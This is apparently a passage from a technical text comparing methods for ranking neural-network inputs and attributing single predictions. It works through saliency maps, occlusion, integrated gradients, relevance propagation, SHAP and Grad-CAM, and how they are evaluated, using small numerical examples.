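The program alternates between adjusting the weights and re-estimating the penalty strengths $\alpha_i$ from the data. If an input doesn't help reduce the error, its weights shrink, its $\alpha_i$ rises, and the higher penalty shrinks the weights further. The inputs with the lowest $\alpha_i$ at the end are the most relevant. On the four cases of the worked network, this should push the weights from $x_1$ towards zero, because a network without them fits equally well.

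However, the method can't determine how to divide relevance between two exact copies of an input. In a linear network, the data then determine only the sum of $1/\alpha_1$ and $1/\alpha_2$, so either copy could receive all the relevance. Like the other weight-based measures, the method also depends on how the inputs are scaled.

In the journal article that followed in 2001, Wang and colleagues examined how efficiently and effectively each technique finds good subsets of inputs in noisy, poorly understood real-world data. They concluded that clamping and decision trees generally order the inputs well and consistently, and added that linear correlation "often works well".

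That last remark deserves more attention than it received. Linear correlation needs no network and takes a fraction of a second to calculate. On some of the examples that caused trouble for other measures, it also gives the right answer:

| Data | Correlation of $x_1$ with the output | Correlation of $x_2$ with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Worked network, four cases | 0 | 1 |
| $\tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$, inputs −1 or +1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
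| $X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus noise | 0 | −0.33 |

Clamping at the mean ranked the worked network's inputs in the wrong order for these four cases, and derivatives failed on the saturated network. The correlation succeeds on both because it uses only values that occur in the data. It fails on the third row because the two arms of the parabola cancel, even though $X_1$ has by far the larger effect. It would also give a high score to an irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one.

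The good results of linear correlation therefore suggest that many effects in Wang's data rose or fell steadily. On such data, a complicated measure is unlikely to do much better than a simple one. Future comparisons should include linear correlation as a baseline, because there is no reason to train a network just to rank the inputs if the resulting measure can't beat it. Like NSA, though, a correlation can't show an auditor what a particular network does.

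Studies of subsets are also complicated because the best pair of inputs need not be the two with the highest individual scores. If height in centimetres and height in inches rank first and second, a network given both does no better than one given either, and height with the third-ranked input would probably be a better pair.

### When the methods agree

Pizarroso and colleagues compared derivatives with Garson's measure and the connection-weight sum on the iris data, a set of measurements of three species of flower. For the network's setosa output, the mean derivatives resembled the connection-weight sums, and the root mean squares of the derivatives resembled Garson's shares. One would expect this, because the mean and the connection-weight sum keep the signs, whereas the other two measures ignore them.

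| Input | Mean sensitivity | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Petal length | −0.071 | 0.124 |
| Petal width | −0.068 | 0.118 |
| Sepal width | +0.031 | 0.059 |
| Sepal length | −0.013 | 0.030 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so the example can't show which kind of measure is better. Separating them would require an input whose effect changes direction, and the output for another species, versicolor, has such inputs. Versicolor petals are larger than those of setosa and smaller than those of virginica, so the probability of versicolor should first rise and then fall as the petals get longer. The mean sensitivity to petal length is −0.099, which Pizarroso and colleagues interpret as a higher probability for smaller petals. But the standard deviation is 0.176, which suggests that the slope varies greatly and the mean describes only part of the effect.

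They also timed the methods on networks with up to 90 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10,000 cases. Garson's measure and the connection-weight sum were fastest. Derivatives and the profile method took about the same time, and drawing a separate curve for every case was slowest. Derivatives have an advantage when a network has several outputs, because one run of the derivative program covers all the outputs, while the other functions need a separate run for each.

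### Training the network again

A method that is accurate on one network is of limited use if it ranks the inputs differently on another network trained on the same data from different random weights. Suppose two inputs have average scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and each score varies independently between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. An analyst who trains only one network will then get the order wrong about 24% of the time. An analyst who averages the scores over 50 networks will almost never get it wrong.

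Beck's 2018 article on NeuralNetTools examines how retraining affects the connection-weight sum. Pizarroso and colleagues repeated the analysis for derivatives, and say that the sum depends heavily on the network's structure and starting weights. Saturation could cause this, because different starting weights can leave different units saturated.

Still, the raw sums can change without changing the ranking. If every sum doubles in a new network, for example, the ranking stays the same. The guide to NeuralNetTools on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, advises users to interpret only the signs and relative sizes of the sums. A fair test of stability should therefore compare ranks or shares.

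Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks with one hidden unit, 50 with ten and 50 with twenty on data simulated from their earlier formula, $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus noise. They recorded the mean, minimum and maximum of each summary of the sensitivities. They conclude that the summaries vary negligibly between networks once the networks have enough hidden units to predict the output precisely.

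One hidden unit isn't enough for this formula, because the output of a single S-shaped unit can only rise or only fall as $X_1$ increases. The network can therefore follow at most one arm of the parabola. Starting weights that lead it to the right arm give a positive mean slope, and those that lead it to the left arm give a negative one.

The test supports derivatives under very favourable conditions, with independent inputs and noise that made up less than half a percent of the output's variance. In De Oña and Garrido's bus survey, by contrast, derivative-based scores varied enormously between 50 networks of the same size. Passengers' ratings of a bus service are noisy and tend to be correlated, so networks with similar errors can have very different slopes. A good fit helps, as Pizarroso and colleagues say, but on real data an analyst can't reduce the error below the noise, and many different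 networks may reach that limit.

Deep networks have the same problem. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) reports on 50 retrained copies of P-NET, a network whose structure follows biological knowledge. The original importance scores came from a network trained with one random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Retraining can change the scores even when the accuracy stays similar, because when several inputs are informative, different networks can rely on different ones. No seed is better than another, so the new scores are as plausible as the original ones. The paper therefore recommends reporting a distribution of scores.

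However, repeated training doesn't reveal every kind of arbitrariness. Agreement between runs may come from the training algorithm rather than the data, as with the stable clamping rankings that Wang and colleagues reported.

### Why researchers favoured different methods

These studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different things. The table also includes Montaño and Palmer's simulation, which compared slopes between group averages with three older measures.

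| Study | Main test | Favoured method | Who had proposed or promoted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | finding good subsets in real data | clamping, decision trees | the same researchers |
| Gevrey and colleagues | usefulness and stability on real data | derivatives | two of the same researchers |
| Montaño and Palmer | known order, continuous and categorical inputs | numeric sensitivity analysis | the same researchers |
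| Olden and colleagues | known order, Monte Carlo simulation | connection-weight sum | the same researchers |
| Kemp and colleagues | known order, linear, nonlinear and collinear data | randomising the inputs | the same researchers |
| Fischer | simulation of nonlinear regression | Garson's measure | Garson |
| Pizarroso and colleagues | stability over 50 starts | derivatives | the same researchers, in their software |

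In every study except Fischer's, the researchers favoured a method they had devised or were promoting. People who develop a measure usually have a particular idea of importance in mind and test the measure by that idea, so this pattern needn't mean that anyone chose the data unfairly. Montaño and Palmer, for example, wanted scores that work for categories, so they judged the measures by Phi coefficients. A researcher who cares about the shape of an effect will prefer derivatives or profiles.

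Newer simulations with correlated inputs have the same difficulty. Hooker and Mentch judged permutation importance by the coefficients in the formula, while Borgonovo and colleagues judged it by what each input adds to the others. Because these standards differ, more data or more random starts wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Garson's measure and the connection-weight sum each fail on simple functions that the other handles correctly, so neither is a safe default when the analyst can run the network on data. Randomising the inputs has performed best across different kinds of simulated relationships. However, Kemp and colleagues tested their own method, and strong correlations can still distort it. Derivatives are more informative but require a network that fits well, several random starts and a check for binary inputs.

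An analyst with an unusual data set can also compare the measures on it directly. They keep the real inputs, with their correlations and gaps, and replace the real output with one calculated from a formula they consider realistic, plus some noise. They then train perhaps 20 networks on the artificial output and check which measure ranks the inputs in the order that follows from the formula under the definition of importance they need. This takes minutes with 1,000 cases and 20 inputs, and it tests the measures on the analyst's own correlations and sample size.

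## From ranking variables to explaining one prediction

Most of the measures described so far give one ranking of the inputs for a whole data set. This suits inputs such as age or blood pressure, which mean the same thing in every case, but is of little use for photographs. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a dog's nose in one picture and a patch of sky in the next, so we learn almost nothing from its average importance. The same is true of the tenth word of a text. Researchers working on images and texts therefore asked which pixels or words mattered for a particular prediction. Two of their early methods applied familiar measures to a single case.

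### The derivative drawn as a picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For an image $I$, the network calculates a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$. If the score were linear, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ it behaves almost like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives:

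$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour pixel consists of three numbers (red, green and blue), so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues shaded each pixel by the largest of the three in absolute value. The result is a sensitivity map, also called a saliency map.

This is the classical sensitivity, computed for one case instead of averaged over many. In the worked network, the derivatives at (0.5, 0.5) are −1.211 for $x_1$ and 0.967 for $x_2$. If the two inputs were pixels, the map would show $x_1$ slightly brighter than $x_2$. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues note that Baehrens and co-authors had used a similar technique in 2010. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) also treats the maps as a new use of sensitivity analysis, after its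 earlier uses in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling.

How the analyst turns the derivatives into shades affects what the viewer sees. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels often have much larger derivatives than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless the analyst caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile. The signs of the derivatives can also mislead. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it easier to recognise, while brightening a dark ball on a light background makes it harder, so the derivatives have opposite signs although the ball matters equally in both images. Taking absolute values avoids this problem but hides whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score.

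### Covering part of the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They called this a sensitivity analysis. It is clamping applied to one case, except that they fixed a whole patch of pixels at once and recorded the output instead of the error.

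In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the network was most sensitive to the wheel.

Patches are necessary because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so covering one pixel of the dog's face would change almost nothing. The size of the square therefore affects the map. The method is also slow, because every position requires another run of the network. Moving a square of 50 by 50 pixels in steps of 5 across an image of 224 by 224 takes 1,225 runs.

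At (0.5, 0.5) in the worked network, replacing an input with zero changes the output exactly as clamping it at its mean did. If we score each input by how much the output falls from 0.443, $x_1$ gets −0.481 and $x_2$ gets 0.443.

### What would change the output and what produced it

Several of the later methods rest on one objection to sensitivity maps. Montavon and colleagues argue that for a network that detects cars, the derivative answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not "what makes this image a car?" Their argument has three premises:

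1. Explaining a prediction means accounting for the value of the output, for instance by dividing it among the inputs.
2. The derivatives don't do this. Their squares add up to the squared length of the gradient (the list of all the derivatives), which measures how steep the function is at that point.
3. An input can therefore have a large derivative and contribute nothing to the output, or have a derivative of zero and contribute everything.

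The second premise is simple mathematics. The saturated network $y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$ proves half of the third premise, because at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ contributes 1.0 of the output of 1.1 even though its derivative is negligible.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the other half with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, because replacing them with the hidden parts of the bird would raise the score for "rooster". Yet the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. This example is less convincing than saturation, because uncovering the bird requires large, coordinated changes to many pixels. A derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel, so it need not be large at the flowers.

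The first premise is a choice about what to explain, and one can reasonably reject it. Someone who wants to know how to change a prediction slightly needs the derivative. In the worked network, raising $x_1$ from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the output by about 0.012, and only the derivative predicts this. A rejected loan applicant might sensibly ask both "what should I change?" and "why was I rejected?" The answers can differ, and a user who mistakes one for the other will be misled.

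The two questions are also more alike than the argument suggests. Dividing up an output requires a baseline to compare it with, such as the output for a black image. An attribution thus also describes a change, but a large one, from the baseline to the actual case. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) makes the connection explicit by dividing up the output with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby reference point. If the reference point is an infinitesimal step from the image in the direction that lowers the output fastest, each pixel's share is proportional to its squared derivative. The method then leaves almost all of the output undistributed, because it doesn't divide up the value at the reference point.

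### Gradient times input

The simplest way to account for the output is to multiply each derivative by the input's value:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each input by its derivative is meant to correct a fault of the plain derivative, which does not reflect whether the input is present. In a linear model, the product $x_i w_i$ is exactly what input $i$ adds to the output. Montavon and colleagues show that the products also add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases. Dividing each product by the output gives the weight product measure, but with the true derivative in place of the connection-weight sum.

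At (0.5, 0.5) in the worked network, the attributions are 0.5 × (−1.211) = −0.606 for $x_1$ and 0.5 × 0.967 = 0.484 for $x_2$. They add up to −0.122, but the output is +0.443. The tanh units are nonlinear, so the slope at (0.5, 0.5) is a poor guide to how the output changes between zero and that point.

Biases cause a similar error in ReLU networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.001$ the output is only 0.001, but gradient times input assigns 10.001 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. Just below $x = 10$, the attribution to $x$ is zero.

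Smilkov and colleagues add an objection specific to images. If black is coded as 0, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises it correctly. Multiplying by the image can also make a map look sharper than it is, because edges in the photograph appear in the map even if the derivatives have none.

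### SmoothGrad

Sensitivity maps often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the network might depend on these scattered pixels, or that its derivatives might fluctuate so quickly that their values at one exact image mean little. In support of the second explanation, they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that a pixel's derivatives changed considerably along the way.

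Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, calculates the sensitivity map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ from the section on derivatives shows the effect. It is a straight line with tiny wiggles, and its slope ranges from −9 to +11. With noise of $\sigma = 0.01$, the average slope over very many copies is 1, which describes the function well. With only 50 copies, the estimate has a standard error of about 1, because averaging 50 values reduces random variation by a factor of about seven.

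The network in the worked example has no rapid fluctuations to remove. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the averages are about −0.99 and 0.96, compared with −1.211 and 0.967 before. SmoothGrad still measures slopes, averaged over a neighbourhood, so the objection that slopes fail to account for the output still applies. SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

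### Integrated gradients

Derivatives and covering can both miss important inputs when a network's output saturates. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with the output $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Covering either input with 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is sufficient. Both inputs therefore appear irrelevant, although covering them together would reduce the output to 0.

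Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case $x$. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input $i$ the attribution

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\,(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The line passes through the steep part of the curve before it reaches the flat part. In the example above, with a baseline of zero, each input has a slope of 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

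For the worked network, the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) consists of the points $(0.5\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$. The net inputs of the two hidden units are $1.5\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$. The average slope of tanh between 0 and a net input $z$ is $\tanh(z)/z$, which is 0.905/1.5 = 0.603 for the first unit and 0.462/0.5 = 0.924 for the second. Combining these average slopes with the weights gives

$$IG_1 = 0.5\,(2 \times 0.603 - 2 \times 0.924) = -0.321$$
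$$IG_2 = 0.5\,(0.603 + 0.924) = 0.764$$

The attributions add up to 0.443, the difference between the outputs at the case and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any network whose output is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere.

For larger networks, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ equally spaced points. With $m = 1$, a zero baseline and the derivative taken at the case itself, the formula reduces to gradient times input, and the attributions here add up to −0.122. The total is 0.300 with 4 points and 0.437 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly the right total. This check can reveal that there are too few points, but not that the baseline is a poor choice.

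They also applied the method to a network that reads a question and predicts what type of answer it calls for. The words "how many" received high attributions when the network predicted a number, as they should. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer. This kind of fault is much easier to see in a single case than in a ranking over a whole data set.

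### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the inputs. It aims to cure the derivative's failure to account for the output. Montavon and colleagues compare the process to an electric current, which divides at each junction without any being lost. Let $h_j$ be the signal from unit $j$ and $R_k$ the relevance of unit $k$ in the next layer. The basic rule is

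$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{r} h_r w_{rk} + \epsilon}\,R_k$$

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to the signal it sent forward. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but the total relevance is preserved exactly only if $\epsilon = 0$.

In the worked network, the hidden units contribute +0.905 and −0.462 to the output, so these are their relevances. The first unit's net input of 1.5 consists of 1.0 from $x_1$ and 0.5 from $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the unit's relevance, 0.603, and $x_2$ gets one third, 0.302. The second unit's net input of 0.5 consists of 1.0 from $x_1$ and −0.5 from $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets twice the unit's relevance, −0.924, and $x_2$ gets −1 times that relevance, +0.462. The totals are −0.321 for $x_1$ and 0.764 for $x_2$, the same as integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

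The two methods agree because, with one layer of tanh or ReLU units, no biases and a linear output, both use each unit's average slope between zero and its current net input. For a ReLU, this average equals the slope at the current net input. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) prove more generally that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in any network built from piecewise linear units, provided that the denominators include the biases.

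Other versions of the rule treat positive and negative signals separately. Samek and colleagues describe one that multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative shares by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ ignores negative signals. In the worked network, the first hidden unit then receives the whole output of 0.443 and passes two thirds of it to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. The attributions are 0.295 and 0.148, the same 67% to 33% split as in Garson's measure. The theoretical justification for this version applies to ReLU networks, not tanh networks, but the example shows that two rules can both preserve the total and still give different answers about which input matters more and whether $x_1$ raised the output.

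Samek and colleagues also value the signs of the relevance scores. In a text that a network correctly classified as medical, relevance propagation marked "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against that class. Their sensitivity map could not distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, but only because they had taken absolute values.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection, that the result depends on how the network is built. They use two networks:

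$$\mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, yet relevance propagation gives them different attributions. So does DeepLIFT, a related method by Shrikumar and colleagues that compares each unit's signal with its signal at a baseline. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's standard rule for nonlinear units gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. This consistency is an advantage for someone who only wants to explain the output, because the predictions provide no basis for choosing between the two DeepLIFT results.

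### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a group fairly among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time. Each receives the amount by which the earnings grow when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining. To apply this to a prediction, we treat the inputs as the members. An input that has joined has its actual value, and one that hasn't has its baseline value. With $N$ inputs, the attribution of input $i$ is

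$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have joined.

For the worked network with a zero baseline, the four outputs we need are 0 with neither input present, 0 with only $x_1$, 0.924 with only $x_2$, and 0.443 with both.

| Order of joining | Change when $x_1$ joins | Change when $x_2$ joins |
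|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 | 0.443 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | −0.481 | 0.924 |
| Average | −0.241 | 0.684 |

The averages add up to 0.443. Covering an input, by contrast, measures only the change when that input joins last, so it fails on $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, where whichever input joins last adds nothing. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because they average over both orders, and each input joins first in one of them.

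*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which assigns each input a Shapley value for a particular prediction. Lundberg and Lee grouped several existing methods into one class and proved that only one solution in this class has a certain set of desirable properties. SHAP software usually replaces omitted inputs with values from a sample of real cases and averages the results, so it doesn't rely on a single baseline.

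Sundararajan and colleagues likewise claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy their axioms. The two claims are compatible because the classes and axioms differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they supply new sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely. An analyst still has to decide which axioms suit the question, since such proofs only show what follows from them.

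Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide credit differently for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With a zero baseline and inputs of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input 0.5. If the function describes how many bicycles a workshop can build from $x_1$ frames and $x_2$ pairs of wheels, integrated gradients credits only the frames because they are in short supply, while Shapley values credit both parts because a bicycle needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues thought it misleading to credit only one input, so they added a rule to DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

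Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each additional input. Adding the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one at a time, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. In practice, programs sample some of the orders or treat patches of the image as single inputs.

### What happens when the baseline changes

The attributions for the same case can change completely with the baseline. The table gives attributions for the output of 0.443 at (0.5, 0.5) using four baselines, the last three of which are cases in the data.

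| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients ($x_1$ / $x_2$) | Shapley values ($x_1$ / $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.321 / 0.764 | −0.241 / 0.684 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.443 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.443 | 0 / 0.886 | 0 / 0.886 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.443 | −0.642 / 1.528 | 0 / 0.886 |

With the baseline (−0.5, 0.5), the output is the same at both points, so there is no difference to explain. In the last row, both inputs differ from the baseline, and integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a substantial negative attribution, while its Shapley value is zero. Integrated gradients uses the straight line between the two points, which runs through the middle of the square, where there are no data and $x_1$ does affect the output. The Shapley calculation uses only the four corners, which are all in the data. Averaging the Shapley values over all four cases as baselines, as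 a SHAP program would, gives 0 for $x_1$ and 0.443 for $x_2$.

Sundararajan and colleagues had the opposite worry, that Shapley values would mix the case and the baseline into combinations unlike anything in the training data. This can easily happen with photographs, where half the pixels may come from one picture and half from another. But a straight line from a black image to the photograph also passes through unnaturally dark pictures, so both methods can require the network to extrapolate.

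For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, such as a black image. The black ball then gets an attribution of zero again, because any pixel that equals its baseline does. With a white baseline, the ball would get a nonzero attribution and the white background would get zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline according to what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits on a black background, they used an all-black image. For DNA sequences, they used either the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep the letters but destroy the patterns.

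The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. In an example from the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, the final output is the logistic function of $x_1 + x_2$. An input of 100 gets an attribution of 0.5 if the other input is 0, but only 0.25 if the other is also 100, because the output can't rise above 1 and the two inputs share the same increase. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the score before the final function, where each input of 100 contributes 100 in both cases.

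### Grad-CAM

Another weakness of pixel maps based on derivatives is that, if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" can look almost the same as the map for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by working with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across the image, and each produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each location. In the late layers, these patterns can be parts of objects, such as a dog's face.

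Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every number in feature map $A^k$ and averages it over the $Z$ locations. This gives the map a weight for class $c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

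The worked network has no grid, so this example uses a different network. Suppose one feature map responds to fur, with values of 4 on the left of the image and 0 on the right, and another responds to wheels, with values of 0 and 5. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.2, the totals are 2 on the left and −1 on the right. The final map shows 2 on the left and 0 on the right.

The method resembles gradient times input, with the late feature maps as the inputs. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its results were very similar to those of covering patches and took a small fraction of the computation. However, the map is coarse. In the networks they used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 locations, so each location stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The map can show that the network used the cat's head but not whether it used the whiskers. Because the method drops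 negative totals, the map also can't show which parts of the image counted against the class.

### Use on current models

Recent work on image networks still uses both the classical methods and their successors. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used Sobol indices to rank the eight inputs of a small network for diagnosing diabetes, but found this practically impossible for large image networks. For VGG-16, one such network, they instead changed one pixel at a time and mapped the effect on each block of layers. The maps for red, green and blue differed clearly in the first block but looked alike in the fourth, which suggests that the later layers respond more to shape than to colour. They mention that the NeuralSens package offers more general versions of the pixel calculation.

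Miao and Matveev admit that they could draw few firm conclusions from these maps, possibly because they measured the change in the overall size of a block's output. A pixel that alters the output's pattern but not its size therefore scores zero. They then compared Grad-CAM with another visualisation technique on ultrasound data.

*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) looks for patterns of pixels that a prediction is sensitive to, instead of scoring each pixel separately. It splits a medical image into the most sensitive patterns and a remainder, which it warns against treating as irrelevant or causally uninvolved. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) compares methods by the question each answers. It distinguishes gradients, which measure local sensitivity, from methods that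 accumulate sensitivity along a path and methods that divide up the prediction, and it cites path methods from as recently as 2026.

These studies cover images and tabular data, so they don't show how widely developers use attributions on current language models. But the methods can also be applied to text. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on an English-to-German translation system, with a baseline that set the numbers representing each word to zero. Most of the attribution for the German word "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "morgen" went to "morning". Each word or word fragment that such a system produces is a separate prediction and needs its own attributions. The translation system needed 100 to 1,000 points per integral, so explaining a 500-word answer this way would take at least 50,000 gradient calculations.

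## How sensitivity maps perform against later visualisation methods

Nobody knows which pixels of a photograph a network relied on, so researchers test sensitivity maps indirectly. They destroy the highlighted pixels, replace the trained weights with random ones, or plant a feature that the network has to use. The plain derivative does well on some of these tests and worse than chance on others.

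### Destroying the highlighted pixels

If a map marks the pixels that matter, destroying the brightest ones first should quickly lower the network's score for the class it predicted. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a deletion test. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the map. They then filled the squares with random values, starting with the highest-ranked one and stopping after 100, or 15.7% of the image. The map's result is the average fall in the class score $f$ over all the steps:

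$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares and $L$ is the number of squares destroyed. They repeated the process ten times and averaged over 5,040 images from each of three collections, one of objects (ILSVRC2012) and two of scenes (SUN397 and MIT Places).

Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and with deconvolution, which passes the output's signal back through the layers and discards negative signals. Relevance propagation had the best result on all three image collections, deconvolution came second and sensitivity maps last. On SUN397, destroying squares of the image in the order given by the sensitivity maps did worse than destroying them in random order. They attribute this to the network's training on MIT Places, because its derivatives may mean little on images from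 another collection.

A map can also score below chance on a network's own data. At (0.5, 0.5), the worked network's output is 0.443 and the derivative is larger for $x_1$, so the test destroys $x_1$ first. Setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the output to 0.924, and then setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it to 0. The falls from the original output are 0, −0.481 and 0.443, which average −0.013. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would give the opposite order, which averages 0.295, and a random order would average 0.141. The size of the derivative shows that $x_1$ has a strong effect, but not that $x_1$ was lowering the output. Relevance propagation keeps the signs, whereas the sensitivity maps in this test had discarded them, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

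All five researchers had also helped to develop relevance propagation. They argue that the test doesn't favour the method, because the way they destroy the squares doesn't depend on its rules. This is true, but they also acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. A derivative predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas filling a square with random values is a large change.

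They also compared the file sizes of the saved maps, reasoning that a good map contains little noise. On SUN397, the average PNG file was 183 KB for sensitivity maps, 166 KB for deconvolution and 154 KB for relevance propagation. File size reflects how tidy a map is but not how accurate it is, since a blank map would have the smallest file.

A more serious objection is that the damaged images are unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network has to extrapolate. The result then depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran a deletion test, in which a lower score is better, on maps of silicon wafers. When zeros replaced the deleted pixels, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) scored 0.221 with its attention-based map, and a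 convolutional network scored 0.486 with Grad-CAM. With blurring instead of zeros, the order reversed: the transformer scored 0.693 and the convolutional network scored 0.559.

### Training again on the damaged images

The remove-and-retrain test avoids most of this extrapolation. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues calculated a map for every training and test image. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, varying the share replaced from 10% to 90%, and then trained a network from scratch on the altered images. If the maps ranked the informative pixels highest, this network should be inaccurate.

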